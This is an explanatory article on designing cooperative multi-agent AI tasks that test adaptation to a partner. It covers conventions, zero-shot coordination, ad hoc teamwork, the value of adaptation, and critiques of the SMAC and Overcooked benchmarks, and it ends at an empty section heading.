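# Designing cooperative tasks that require adapting to a partner, and telling adaptation from luck

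## Cooperative tasks, partners and conventions

In artificial intelligence research, a cooperative task is a job that two or more agents do together for a shared reward. Researchers use such tasks to test whether an agent can work with a partner it has never met. Often the job is easy, but coordinating is hard because there are several good ways to do it.

Two cooks make soup in a small kitchen. One fetches onions and fills the pots while the other plates and serves the soup, and they make just as much if they swap jobs. One cook has worked there for years and always does the onions. If a newcomer also goes for the onions, they will get in the way and finished soup will sit in the pot. A newcomer who watches for a minute will notice the habit and take the plates. A newcomer who has only ever done plates will also take them, without looking up, so you can't tell from the number of bowls served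 which of these two adapted.

The newcomer here is the *tested agent*, whose ability to adapt an experimenter wants to measure. Papers often call it the "ego agent". The old hand is the partner. The onion habit is the *partner type*, a hidden trait that fixes how the partner behaves, such as a preferred strategy or skill level.

### One reward, several partial views

Most papers in the field describe a cooperative task as a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. A Markov decision process is a game that moves in steps, where the next state depends only on the present state, the actions taken and chance. "Partially observable" means that an agent may see only part of that state, and "decentralised" means that each agent chooses its own actions based only on what it has observed. *ConventionPlay* (Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin, 2026) sets out a version in which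 all agents act at each step, the state changes, all agents receive the same reward, and each gets its own new observation. An *episode* is one complete run of the game.

A *policy* is an agent's rule for choosing actions. It assigns a probability to each possible next action based on the agent's history, which is everything the agent has observed and done so far in the episode. J(π, π′) is the average total reward over an episode when policy π plays with policy π′. In a fully cooperative game, both players want to maximize this same number, so neither has a reason to deceive the other.

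Because a policy takes the history as input, it can respond differently to different partners without being changed after training. An example is the rule "if the other cook has picked up an onion, fetch a plate." A *fixed plan* is a policy that acts the same way whatever the partner is like, such as "always fetch a plate."

Even when both cooks can see the whole kitchen, the newcomer doesn't know how the other cook likes to work. Sriraman and colleagues emphasize this uncertainty about which solution the partner prefers much more than uncertainty about hidden parts of the kitchen.

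### Conventions and best responses

The idea of a convention comes from philosophy, above all from David Lewis's 1969 book *Convention*. *Convention for One Thought* (2026) summarises Lewis's definition of a convention as a regularity in behaviour that solves a coordination problem in a group, where the members want to coordinate and there is more than one plausible way to do it. Some groups shake hands, some bow and some kiss on the cheek. Any of these works once a group settles on it, and the group could have settled on another. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most accounts share the idea that conventions are "up to us" and do not follow from human nature or from the rest of the world.

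Shih, Sawhney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Critical Role of Conventions in Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration*, distinguish rule-dependent from convention-dependent behaviour, which is useful for building tests. In their small example, two players each pull one of four arms, and they score only if both pull the same arm and that arm carries a prize. If only one arm carries a prize, any sensible partner will pull it, and the behaviour is rule-dependent. If two arms carry prizes, the pair has to settle on one of them, and the behaviour is convention-dependent. A player has something to learn about a particular partner only in the second case.

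A program can't directly check Lewis's definition, so Sriraman and colleagues define conventions by score. They define a convention as a set of policies that earn a high reward when paired with one another, much as any two French speakers can get a job done together. A policy can belong to several such sets, like a person who speaks French and English, and some sets may earn much higher rewards than others. We can still take a working definition from Lewis: a *convention* is one of several workable ways to do a joint task, and it succeeds only if both sides follow it.

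The *best response* to a partner is the policy that earns the most with that partner. With the cook who always does onions, it is to take the plates. A partner whose policy never changes is effectively part of the kitchen to the other player, which makes a best response simpler to find. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) used this approach in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*. They built a model that imitates human players, placed it inside the game, and trained a single agent to play with it.

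Papers also use "best response" more loosely, for the policy with the highest average reward over a population of partners. This use can mislead because, as Sriraman and colleagues point out, such a policy may get less reward with a given partner than a specialist would, since it has to spend time working out which partner it has. It may also never work that out. Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination*, argue that training against many partners tends to get stuck on a static generalist, a policy that does tolerably with all partners without adapting to any of them. Training against a varied population is therefore weak evidence that an agent adapts.

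### Trained together, tested with strangers

The usual way to train agents for a shared task is *self-play*, in which the learning algorithm controls all the players and improves them together. Self-play has produced superhuman play in chess and Go, but in cooperative games it tends to produce agents that do very well with the partners they trained with and badly with others.

*A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) gives a simple example in which two robots approach each other and must swerve. In self-play, each pair learns to swerve left or learns to swerve right, and nothing in the task favours either. Two robots from separate training runs crash half the time when paired. Pairing agents from different runs is called *cross-play*, and researchers often measure how far agents depend on private conventions by the drop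 in performance from self-play to cross-play.

Agents that score well with their training partners can score far worse with new ones. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, trained agents on Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see one another's cards but not their own and share information through a limited number of hints. Agents trained with one leading method of the time averaged about 24 out of a possible 25 points with their training partners, but about 2.5 with agents from other runs of the same method. In one pairing, an agent used a hint about a certain colour to tell its partner to discard the first card in the partner's hand, but the partner took the hint as a signal to play the second.

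Ni and colleagues attribute the failure to training, where two policies that develop together visit only the situations they create. An unfamiliar partner leads the agent into other situations, for which its training gives little guidance. Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, call agents trained by self-play "brittle and stubborn" collaborators.

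Carroll and colleagues use two small examples to explain why the same method works so well in competitive games. In a zero-sum game, an agent that plans for the strongest reply can only gain when its opponent does something unexpected. It expects 3 points, and gets 7 when the human makes a mistake. In a shared-reward game, a partner's unexpected move hurts both players. The agent counts on the human to join it in the best option, worth 8, but the human does something else and both get 1.

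### Zero-shot coordination, ad hoc teamwork and adaptation

Two research problems concern cooperation between partners who have never met. Papers often conflate them. Strouse and colleagues, for example, treat their names as synonyms. The problems differ in who the partners are.

The aim of *zero-shot coordination* is to work well with an independently trained partner from the first meeting. Hu and colleagues imagine designers who build agents separately and may agree beforehand on a general training method, but not on the resulting strategies. In their example game, two players each pull one of ten levers and score only if they pull the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. Self-play agents settle on one of the nine and then fail with strangers who have settled on another. Their method, other-play, trains an agent with copies of itself for which the interchangeable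 levers have been shuffled, so a habit such as "always the third lever" scores poorly. Agents trained this way all pull the 0.9 lever, since it is the only one that stands out, and they score 0.9 with strangers, just as they did in training.

In *ad hoc teamwork*, one agent has to work with teammates it has not met and does not control. *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams* (Stone, Kaminka and colleagues, 2010) posed the problem and proposed a test for it. The evaluator draws a competent team from a pool, replaces one randomly chosen member with the candidate, and adds up the scores over many draws. *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* (Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues, 2022) lists the assumptions that define the problem: the newcomer has had no chance to coordinate in advance, it cannot change its teammates' policies, and everyone shares a common goal, though some may also have private aims.

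Treutlein and colleagues use the lever game to show how much the two problems can differ. If the teammates all come from self-play, each pulls one of the nine levers that pay a full point, and none pulls the tenth, which pays 0.9. The newcomer therefore earns nothing by pulling the 0.9 lever, the right choice in zero-shot coordination, and can do no better than guess among the other nine.

The players in both versions of that game act only once, so none of them adapts to a partner. *Adaptation during play* means that an agent's behaviour changes within an episode because of what this particular partner has done. The formal definition of ad hoc teamwork allows this but does not require it, and Mirsky and colleagues allow the newcomer's policy to be either static or adaptable. *Making Friends in the Dark* (2023), by contrast, describes ad hoc teamwork as requiring agents to adapt on the fly,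 and uses "few-shot teamwork" for cases where teams get a practice phase before the final evaluation. Hu and colleagues describe pure zero-shot coordination as leaving no time to update a policy, while Ni and colleagues hold that doing it well requires adapting to the partner. These last two positions conflict less than they seem to, because an agent can respond to what it observes even if its policy is never updated.

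A second round makes it possible to observe whether players adapt. Treutlein and colleagues describe a two-round game in which each player pulls one of two levers and learns after the first round which one the other pulled. Players who matched by luck can guarantee a second match if both repeat their choice or both switch. If one repeats and the other switches, they will always fail to match in the second round. So even the rule for responding to a partner can be a convention, and two agents that both respond to each other may still fail to coordinate.

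### The Overcooked kitchen

Most experiments in this field use a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*, which Carroll and colleagues built in 2019. Two cooks move around a small kitchen on a grid. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, pour it into a dish and carry it to a serving area. Each delivery earns both players 20 points, and the aim is to deliver as many soups as possible within a time limit, which was 400 steps in the original experiments. At each step a cook can move in one of four directions, stand still, or "interact" with whatever is in front of it.

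The original game has five layouts. Cramped Room is so tight that the cooks keep bumping into each other. In Asymmetric Advantages, the two sides of the kitchen suit different jobs. Coordination Ring is a loop around a central counter. Forced Coordination splits the kitchen so that neither cook can serve a dish without the other. In Counter Circuit, passing onions across the counter is faster than carrying them around it, but players do not easily discover this. *Controllable Complementarity* (2025) still used these five layouts, with a reward of 1 per dish and episodes of 1,000 steps. These settings vary between papers, so raw scores are rarely comparable.

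Coordination Ring comes closest to the story of the two cooks. For any given part of the job, the self-play agents usually relied on traffic moving in one direction, clockwise or anticlockwise, and could not handle the other. Human players had no such preference, and the agents kept colliding with them until the human gave way. Carroll and colleagues observed this informally and did not measure it, but it shows a difficulty for any test of adaptation, because the pair got moving again when the human, not the agent, adapted.

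*Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) added kitchen layouts with tomatoes and considered a person who dislikes onions and so collects only tomatoes. An agent trained by the method of Strouse and colleagues ignored what the person was doing and added onions, and the mixed soup was worth nothing. Failing to adapt lowers the score here, but often does not in the original layouts, where one good cook can make soup alone except in Forced Coordination.

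### The three-route task

A kitchen task is too complex for us to work out exactly what a score means. The three-route task removes nearly everything except the partner's hidden habit.

An agent being tested and its partner play five rounds. In each round, both pick one of three equally good routes without knowing the other's choice, and they succeed if they match. The partner takes the same route every round, whatever the agent does, and the agent isn't told which one. In the basic version, every match earns a point, and both players see each other's choice after each round. In the sparse version, only a match in the last round counts.

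The partner's type is the route it takes. Each of the three routes is a convention, and the best response is to take the same route as the partner. An agent that always takes the first route is following a fixed plan. The partner is designed not to give way, because if it did, like the people in Coordination Ring, an agent that never adapts could still succeed. Real partners vary in how readily they give way. Sriraman and colleagues train their agents with some partners that hold to one convention and others that can follow several, so a good agent also has to find out whether it can lead.

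The most similar published task is the repeated lever game in *Symmetry-Breaking Augmentations for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Hammond, Craggs and colleagues, 2024). It has ten levers and two rounds, and the agent sees its partner's first pull before making its second. Hammond and colleagues trained an agent with five partners, each of which always pulled its own lever. The agent averaged 1.2 points out of a possible 2 with those partners, but only 0.6 with a test group that covered all ten levers. It had learned to adapt to the five partners it knew by following their levers, but had no useful response to the other levers. A second agent, trained while the experimenters shuffled the levers' labels, averaged 1.1 with both groups.

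Even in a game this small, we can't tell from a good score whether the task requires adaptation or whether the agent adapted. A fixed plan or a capable partner working alone might earn as much, and the agent's habits might just happen to suit the partners it met.

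## When the best action depends on the partner

A task can test adaptation only if the best response differs between at least two of the partner types in the test and no single plan does well with all the types.

Many tasks fail to test adaptation because their partners differ only in ways that don't affect what the agent should do. *Who Needs to Know?* (Lauffer, Shah and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of driving. A driver has to know which side of the road other people drive on, but not where they are going or whether their cars have manual gearboxes. An evaluator could test a self-driving car among a thousand drivers who differ only in destination and gearbox without learning whether it adapts.

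### Partners that call for the same response

Lauffer and colleagues call two partner policies *strategically equivalent* if they have exactly the same set of best responses, and they call a set of such policies a *strategic equivalence class*. In their small example, player X picks a row, player Y picks a column, and both receive the number in the cell.

| | Y plays C | Y plays D | Y plays E |
|---|---|---|---|
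| **X plays A** | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **X plays B** | 0 | 1 | 0 |

X should play A if its partner Y plays C or E, and B if Y plays D. X therefore gains nothing by finding out whether Y plays C or E. If Y always makes the same choice, it has three possible policies, but they fall into only two classes based on X's best action.

If Y chooses at random, X's best action depends only on how often Y plays D. X should play A if Y plays D less than half the time, and B if Y plays D more than half the time. Policies for Y that play D exactly half the time form a third class, against which A and B do equally well.

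These classes are the largest groups of partners that X can safely treat as the same. To prove this, Lauffer and colleagues define a map, BR, from each partner policy to its set of best responses. They call a group of partner policies unambiguous if BR gives the same set for every member, so an agent can choose a best response knowing only that its partner belongs to the group. They prove that the unambiguous groups that cannot be enlarged without becoming ambiguous are exactly the preimages of BR, where a preimage is the set of all partner policies that BR maps to one particular set of best responses.

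The proof has two halves. First, all the partner policies with best-response set S form an unambiguous group, which cannot grow because any other policy has a different best-response set. Second, the members of any unambiguous group that cannot grow share some best-response set S. The group must already contain every policy with that set, since any missing one could be added without creating ambiguity, so the group is the preimage of S. Each partner policy has just one set of best responses, so it belongs to just one class, and that class is the least an agent must know about its partner to play optimally.

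Partners in the same class can still lead to different scores. A fast cook and a slow cook might both need the tested agent to take the plates, but the pair will serve more soup with the fast cook. So if an agent scores 200 with one partner and 120 with another, the two partners may still call for the same behaviour. Lauffer and colleagues define a finer, "valued" version of the classes that separates partners who call for the same behaviour but lead to different scores.

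Even when partners fall into two classes, the agent may not have to tell them apart. Suppose that, in the game above, one partner always plays C and another tosses a fair coin to choose between C and D. They belong to different classes because A is the only best response to the first, while A and B are both best responses to the second. But an agent that always plays A does as well as possible with both.

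Rahman, Cui and Stone (2023), in *Minimum Coverage Sets for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents*, offer a way to check for this overlap. A *coverage set* contains at least one best response to every possible partner, and it is minimal if removing any member would leave some partner without one. If a single fixed plan is a best response to every partner in a test, the test doesn't require adaptation. Rahman and colleagues use the idea to choose training partners based on the best responses to them.

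The number of classes can be much larger than the number of plans needed to cover them. Lauffer and colleagues consider a game in which two players score only if they make the same choice, as in one round of the three-route task. If partners may choose at random, every non-empty subset of the routes is the set of best choices for some partner. For example, the first two routes are both best choices with a partner that picks each of them half the time. Three routes therefore give seven classes, but three plans, one for each route, cover all of them.

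### Why watching can replace prior knowledge

Lauffer and colleagues counted the classes in several small kitchens, with episodes of about ten steps. In one called Locked In, two cooks share a pot and have seven steps to make a soup. The onion must go in exactly one step after the tomato, or the soup is ruined. When the cooks can see each other, there are two classes: the left cook takes the onion and the right cook the tomato, or the other way round. When the pot blocks their view, there are six, because the cooks also need a shared understanding of whether the tomato goes in at step 4, 5 or 6.

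In a kitchen called Schelling, both cooks need the same central tile to deliver their onions in time. Play falls into two classes, depending on which cook gets the tile first. Once one cook is standing there, the other can see what to do.

Lauffer and colleagues found only one class in their version of Coordination Ring, where the kitchen is a loop around a central counter and the cooks score when an onion and a tomato are in the same pot. This result is more surprising, because the cooks can divide the ingredients either way, use either pot and take various paths around the counter. The same policy is a best response to every partner the researchers considered, so telling an agent in advance how its partner likes to work is useless here.

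That policy can include a different response to each thing the agent sees the other cook do, so the agent can wait to see where its partner is going and act accordingly. The agent can do this without prior knowledge of its partner whenever the partner's choice becomes visible before the agent has to commit to its own.

Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025), in *OvercookedV2*, make a related argument about games in which every player sees the full state. Each player can work out all the best joint plans from the current state and begin one. The players fail to coordinate only if their plans clash immediately. Otherwise the first moves change the state, and both players can plan again from there. In Schelling, both cooks may step towards the central tile at the same moment, so their plans can clash immediately. Lauffer and colleagues conclude that knowledge about the partner matters in Overcooked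 only when the cooks must choose between incompatible plans simultaneously, which is rare.

Seeing the partner act doesn't help if the agent can't tell what the action means. In the *referential game* that Lauffer and colleagues analyse, one player sees a black or white square and sends a 0 or a 1, and the other player guesses the colour. In two of the game's three classes, the players use one of the two possible codes, and in the third the guesser ignores the signal and is right half the time. The guesser sees the signal but can't discover the code in a single round.

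These counts cover only partners whose policies are best responses or belong to an equilibrium, where neither player could do better by changing its policy alone. A partner outside this group, such as a cook who insists on walking clockwise even into a collision, could add a class to Coordination Ring. Even when one policy suits every partner, a trained agent may not have learned it. The self-play agents in the original Coordination Ring evidently hadn't, since they kept colliding with people.

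### What adaptation is worth

To find how many points an agent can gain by adapting, we need to compare scores, because the number of classes doesn't determine this gain. Suppose a partner has type θ with probability p(θ), and let J(π, θ) be the average total reward when policy π plays with that type. Each sum below is over all types.

- **Best fixed score:** F = max Σ p(θ) J(π, θ), where π must be a fixed plan.
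- **Best inferring score:** A = max Σ p(θ) J(π, θ), where π may be any policy that is not told the type.
- **Informed ceiling:** C = Σ p(θ) max J(π, θ), where π may be a different policy for each type.
- **Value of adaptation:** V = A − F.

F can't exceed A, because an agent that can use what it sees can also ignore it. A can't exceed C, because a single policy for all partner types can't beat the best policy for each type. C − A is how much the agent loses by not knowing its partner's type at the start. In Coordination Ring this loss is zero, at least with sensible partners, but V may still be positive because the agent may have to watch its partner to do well.

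If the three partner types in the basic three-route task are equally likely, an agent that always takes the first route earns 5 points with a third of its partners and nothing with the rest, an average of 1.67. Switching routes on a fixed schedule doesn't help, because every route has a one-in-three chance of matching in every round. An agent that is told its partner's route earns 5 points.

An agent that has to infer the route guesses in the first round, sees what its partner did, and copies it in the other four. It earns a third of a point on average from the guess and 4 points from copying, or 4.33 in total. No agent can do better without being told the type, because nothing reveals the partner's route before the first round. The value of adaptation is 4.33 − 1.67, or about 2.67 points.

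Now suppose that 80 per cent of partners take the first route and 10 per cent take each of the others. Always taking the first route earns 0.8 × 5 = 4.0 points. An agent that starts with the first route and then copies its partner earns 0.8 + 4 = 4.8.

| Mix of partner types | Best fixed score | Best inferring score | Informed ceiling | Value of adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal thirds | 1.67 | 4.33 | 5 | 2.67 |
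| 80, 10 and 10 per cent | 4.0 | 4.8 | 5 | 0.8 |

Both rows have the same rules, the same three types and the same best responses. But with the lopsided mix, an agent that ignores its partner gets 80 per cent of the available points, an average of 4.0. An agent that adapts but misses one in six of the matches it should make also averages 4.0. With equal thirds, the adapting agent would average 3.6 and the other 1.67. An average of 4.0 with the lopsided mix therefore doesn't show whether an agent adapts.

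In general, if the task has n rounds and the most common partner type has probability p, the best fixed score is np and the best inferring score is p + (n − 1). Adaptation is therefore worth (n − 1)(1 − p) points. Adding rounds increases this value, but it always stays below a fraction 1 − p of the n points available. If 95 per cent of partners have the same habit, adaptation is worth less than 5 per cent of the maximum score, however long the game.

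An experimenter could accidentally create such a mix by training a large group of partners that nearly all settle on the same habit. The experimenter would see the problem by scoring each type separately, since the agent that always takes the first route earns 5 with the first type and 0 with the other two.

A signalling game from Ni and colleagues leaves far more room for adaptation. In each of 16 rounds, Alice sees a number from 1 to 4 and sends one of four letters, and Bob guesses the number. A correct guess earns a point and a wrong one loses a point, but either player can bail out and score zero. Bob can work out Alice's code because he learns the true number after each round, unlike the guesser in the referential game.

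If Alice is equally likely to use any of the 24 one-to-one codes, a Bob who always reads the letters the same way is right a quarter of the time and loses half a point per round on average. Bob's best fixed plan is to bail out every time, which scores 0. He would score 16 if he knew the code, and can expect about 13 if he learns it as he plays, because he averages zero points on the first three new letters he sees and can work out the fourth by elimination.

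Even so, an agent may not learn to adapt. Ni and colleagues trained a single Bob with a pool of Alices. As they enlarged the pool, Bob fell behind a system that guessed which kind of Alice it was paired with and switched to a policy specialised for that kind. A high value of adaptation means that adapting would help, but we still have to check whether a given agent does it.

Similar comparisons exist outside cooperative games. In *The Value of Inferring the Internal State of Traffic Participants*, Sunberg, Ho and Kochenderfer (2017) simulated a car that had to move to the far lane of a four-lane freeway. One version of its planning program assumed that all other drivers were average. Another was given each driver's hidden traits, such as preferred speed, following distance and politeness, and others estimated these traits from how the driver behaved. At a rate of one hard braking for every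 two crossings, the program given the traits cut the time to reach the far lane by 9 seconds, or 50 per cent, compared with the one that assumed average drivers.

Inference helped more when the drivers' traits were correlated. The best inferring program closed about half of the gap when the traits varied independently, but inference closed all of it when a single level of aggressiveness fixed every trait. In that case, a driver's preferred speed, which is easy to see, revealed the other traits. Partners with a hidden trait are therefore a better test if the trait shows in their behaviour early enough for the agent to use it.

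The program that assumed average drivers could still see the other cars and react to their positions. Experimenters using a kitchen task must similarly decide whether a fixed plan may step around a cook who is in the way. If it may not, an agent can beat the best fixed score just by avoiding collisions; otherwise the agent has to learn something about the partner's habits. Sunberg and colleagues also tried only one fixed assumption about drivers. Another might have done better, so the gap they measured could overstate the value of inference.

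### Coordinating by shared reasoning

Strangers can sometimes coordinate without learning anything about each other, if they reason in the same way. The standard example is the lever game from Hu and colleagues, in which two players score only if they choose the same lever. Nine levers are worth 1 point and one is worth 0.9, and agents trained by other-play both choose the 0.9 lever. If all ten levers were worth 1 point, strangers could only guess, and they would average 0.1 points. Guessing among the nine 1-point levers averages only about 0.11 (1/9), so strangers should choose the odd lever even if it were worth only 0.2.

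Other-play builds this reasoning into the training objective. Ordinary self-play maximises J(π₁, π₂) over pairs of policies, while other-play maximises the average of J(π₁, φ(π₂)), where φ is a randomly chosen relabelling that leaves the game's rules and rewards unchanged. Such a relabelling can swap two 1-point levers, but not a 1-point lever with the 0.9 lever.

Hu and colleagues prove that if one designer uses other-play, the other designer can't do better with a different learning method. The proof assumes that the levers have no labels. People who lose each other in a city may both head for a famous landmark, which works because they share knowledge that isn't in the rules of the game.

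No agent in this example has a model of its partner. Agents trained by other-play all pull the same lever, so they are all the same type of partner. The best fixed score and the informed ceiling are both 0.9, so the value of adaptation is zero. Agents can therefore get a high cross-play score even if they would never notice that a partner behaves differently.

If self-play partners are spread evenly over the nine 1-point levers, an agent told which lever its partner favours would earn 1 point instead of 0.11. But the value of adaptation is zero, because each player pulls only once and the agent has nothing to observe first. Adaptation has value only if partners differ and the agent has time to learn how they differ and use what it learns. This also matters for training, since there is evidence that agents form models of their partners when they can act on those models.

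Shared reasoning can greatly improve coordination in Hanabi, a harder game. Hu and colleagues applied other-play to it using relabellings of the card colours. Adding other-play raised the average cross-play score of one method from 2.5 to 15.3 out of 25, and that of a stronger method from 17.7 to 22.1. Twenty members of a board game club averaged 15.75 points with an other-play agent and 9.15 with a leading self-play agent. Other-play achieves these large gains with unfamiliar partners, including people, by discouraging arbitrary conventions in training, so the results don't show that the agents adjusted to individual partners.

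In other-play, the designer must supply the relabellings. Agents in *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) learned them instead, which raised the average cross-play score on one layout of Gessler and colleagues' kitchen game from 6.74 to 15.8. *High entropy leads to symmetry-equivariant policies in Dec-POMDPs* (2025) uses a simpler method, a strong reward for random behaviour during training, to stop agents from settling on arbitrary choices. The method made self-play and cross-play scores almost equal in Hanabi and Overcooked, though in one toy game the resulting policy was provably worse than another that also avoided arbitrary choices.

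None of these methods can choose between options that are exactly alike. That is why the three routes in our running example are equally good. If one gave a slightly lower reward, agents could meet there without considering who their partner was.

Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination*, built a game to expose this limit. Two players must pick the same card out of five. During training, the experimenters shuffled the colours and positions separately for each player, so that no card stood out. The players had seven steps to point at cards, and then each chose one privately. Agents trained by other-play did no better than chance, even with their training partners.

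Benintendi and colleagues then let each agent see which parts of the scene its partner's neural network had been attending to one step earlier, and trained it to turn its own attention to the cards its partner would look at next. These agents chose the same card 87 per cent of the time with their training partners and 82 per cent of the time with agents from other runs. When the experimenters removed this view, performance fell back to the level of other-play, so the agents were clearly using information about their current partner. But both players could move towards each other's choice, so we can't tell from this result how well either would do with a partner whose choice was already fixed.

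## Why older benchmarks did not test adaptation

Two of the best-known benchmarks for cooperative agents are a set of small battles in the video game *StarCraft II* and the original Overcooked kitchens. A team could win many of the battles by replaying a memorised list of moves. In the kitchens, agents often did badly with unfamiliar partners, largely because they had never practised in the situations those partners created, and researchers mistook this for a failure to adapt to the partner.

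### Scripts that read only the clock

A task is deterministic if it always starts in the same state and the same actions always have the same results. If a team plays such a task in the best possible way and without randomness, every episode will be identical. A script that lists each agent's action at each step would then lead the team through the same states and earn the same reward. No policy that uses observations can therefore beat the best script, which needs only the time step and the agent's number. Researchers call such a script an *open-loop policy*, and a policy that uses its observations a *closed-loop policy*.

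The argument also covers a single agent whose partner is always the same and never acts at random. In the three-route task, an agent can't rely on a script because the partner's type is drawn at random. If every partner took the first route, the agent could match them every time without looking.

*SMACv2* (Ellis, Cook and colleagues, 2022) tested how well scripts do in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC). In each of its 14 scenarios, every agent controls one unit in a team that fights the game's built-in AI. The researchers trained teams with two leading algorithms, MAPPO and QMIX. Some teams received the usual observations, and others only the time step and each agent's number.

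With MAPPO, the scripts won as often as the normal teams in several scenarios, including a battle between two identical teams of five. When 8 units fought 9, or 27 fought 30, the scripts did much worse than the normal teams but still had high win rates. QMIX produced good scripts for some scenarios where MAPPO had produced none. At least one of the two algorithms produced a good script in all but four scenarios, such as one where 6 units must block a narrow corridor against 24 attackers.

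A failed search doesn't prove that no winning script exists, so the experiment may understate how many battles a script could win. But some of the scripts' wins may have depended on reacting to the enemy's position. Every agent received information about which actions were currently allowed, and attacking an enemy was allowed only within range, so a script could respond a little to where the enemy was.

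In a second analysis, Ellis and colleagues tried to predict trained QMIX teams' estimates of future reward with every feature of the battle hidden. The typical error was 5 to 10 per cent of the average estimate for most of an episode and peaked at about 15 per cent, so the battles evidently went much the same way each time.

The revised benchmark, SMACv2, randomizes unit types and starting positions in each episode. Scripts did not learn to play any of its maps well, even those where normal teams often won.

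Random starts force the agents to look at the battlefield, but they don't give an agent any reason to study its teammates' habits, since the whole team trains together. *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL* (Tessera, Hinckeldey et al., 2025; MARL is multi-agent reinforcement learning) shows how little such agents may need to know about one another. In its Prediction Game, four agents each choose an action and predict what the others will choose, and all share a reward for accurate predictions. Agents can normally see what two of the others did in the previous step, but some are "blind" and receive no observations, not even of their own past actions.

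| Agents | Score with training partners | Score after fixed agents replaced two partners |
|---|---|---|
| With observations and memory | 9.97 | 4.80 |
| With observations, no memory | 9.59 | 4.04 |
| Blind, with a recurrent network | 8.94 | 4.57 |
| Blind, no memory | 9.23 | 4.62 |

Blind agents can do well by settling on predictable actions during training. In the second column of scores, the agents that could see their new partners did about as badly as the blind ones, because they had never needed to use what they saw and so hadn't learned to.

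Tessera and colleagues then trained new agents with two partners that repeated fixed cycles of actions, starting each episode at a random point in the cycle. Agents with memory now learned to predict their partners, those without memory did worse, and blind agents failed. The learning algorithm was the same as before, but the random start now applied to the partners' actions, so the agents had to watch them.

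### The Button Game

An agent can fail with a stranger even when the two have nothing to agree on. Gessler and colleagues illustrate this with a guessing game. Alice sees either a cat or a dog and presses one of N buttons. One of 2N light bulbs then lights up, and Bob has to say which animal Alice saw. Both players gain 10 points if he is right and lose 10 if he is wrong.

If we number the buttons from zero and Alice presses button a, bulb 2a lights up for a cat and bulb 2a + 1 for a dog. An even-numbered bulb therefore always means a cat and an odd-numbered one a dog, so Bob can be right every time without knowing which button Alice likes to press.

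Gessler and colleagues trained ten pairs in self-play. Each pair did perfectly together, but Bobs often failed with Alices from other pairs. Suppose one Alice always presses button 3, so her Bob has learned what bulbs 6 and 7 mean but had little reason to learn the others. When a new Alice presses button 5, bulb 10 or 11 lights up, and Bob may get it wrong even though the same even-odd rule applies. If he guesses at random, he scores zero on average.

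Another Bob, trained with an Alice who pressed buttons at random, saw every bulb and scored perfectly with all the Alices.

The best fixed score and the informed ceiling are both 10 in this task, so the value of adaptation is zero. Self-play agents still score far worse with strangers than with their own partners, but this is because Bob has seen so few bulbs, not because the agents depend on private conventions.

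The referential game described earlier looks similar but is much harder for strangers, because a guesser who has practiced with every signal still doesn't know which code a new partner uses.

### Ten agents in each Overcooked kitchen

The agents that Carroll and colleagues trained for Overcooked behave rather like Bob. Gessler and colleagues observed that when people put plates on several counters, the agents stood in corners or kept putting down and picking up the same onion, even in Cramped Room, the simplest layout. They got stuck because the kitchen looked unfamiliar, although they could still have carried out every step of making soup and there was no disagreement about who should do what.

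To find out how much of the trouble with strangers comes from unfamiliar states, Gessler and colleagues trained ten agents in ordinary self-play on each of the five layouts. They trained another ten per layout in self-play from a wider range of starting states, in two repeated steps:

1. Every pairing of the ten agents played some episodes, and the experimenters saved every tenth state, including the cooks' positions, what they were holding and what was in the pots.
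2. Each agent trained with a copy of itself, starting each episode from a randomly chosen saved state.

They did this ten times during training, and both groups received the same total amount of training. An agent in the second group might start an episode face to face with another cook in a narrow passage, as can happen when strangers meet. But the other cook was a copy of the agent, so the agent never trained with a stranger.

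The table gives average scores and the gap between self-play and cross-play, calculated before rounding.

| Layout | Ordinary self-play | Ordinary cross-play | Gap | Self-play with added states | Cross-play with added states | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 2 | 259 | 255 | 4 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 0 | 277 | 276 | 1 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 61 | 200 | 193 | 8 |
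| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 104 | 184 | 140 | 44 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 118 | 269 | 198 | 71 |

Two layouts had almost no gap to begin with. Small gaps can also be misleading, since people could still confuse trained agents in Cramped Room by leaving plates in odd places. Two agents trained the same way may never do this to each other.

In the other three layouts, some pairs of ordinary agents had failed completely, but none did after training with the added states. Gessler and colleagues conclude that the gap is largely due to poor *state coverage*, because training included too few of the situations that arise with unfamiliar partners. They consider the original Overcooked unsuitable for testing zero-shot coordination.

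The added states closed 87 per cent of the gap in Forced Coordination and 58 per cent in Counter Circuit, but only 40 per cent in Coordination Ring, so "largely" is too strong there.

The gap somewhat understates the improvement in Coordination Ring, because the agents also got better at playing with copies of themselves. Their average score with strangers doubled to 198, close to the 214 that ordinary agents had scored in self-play. With copies of themselves, some agents had found a faster way to work and scored around 300, while about half scored much as before.

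Such differences in skill can create a gap by themselves. Suppose five agents score 300 in self-play, five score 220, and a mixed pair does only as well as its slower member. The self-play average is 260 and the cross-play average is about 238, a gap of 22 points even though no agents have incompatible habits. If this is roughly what happened, most of the remaining 71 points still need another explanation.

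A bigger problem for the conclusion is that the added states came from games with other agents, so they reflected those agents' habits, such as a cook coming the other way round the ring. All ten agents also started from the same collection of states. If most of these showed cooks moving clockwise, all ten agents might have learned to go clockwise. They would then do well together because their habits had become more alike, not because each could handle more situations. Gessler and colleagues tested the agents only with others from the same group, so we can't tell from their scores which explanation is right.

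### Unfamiliar states or clashing habits

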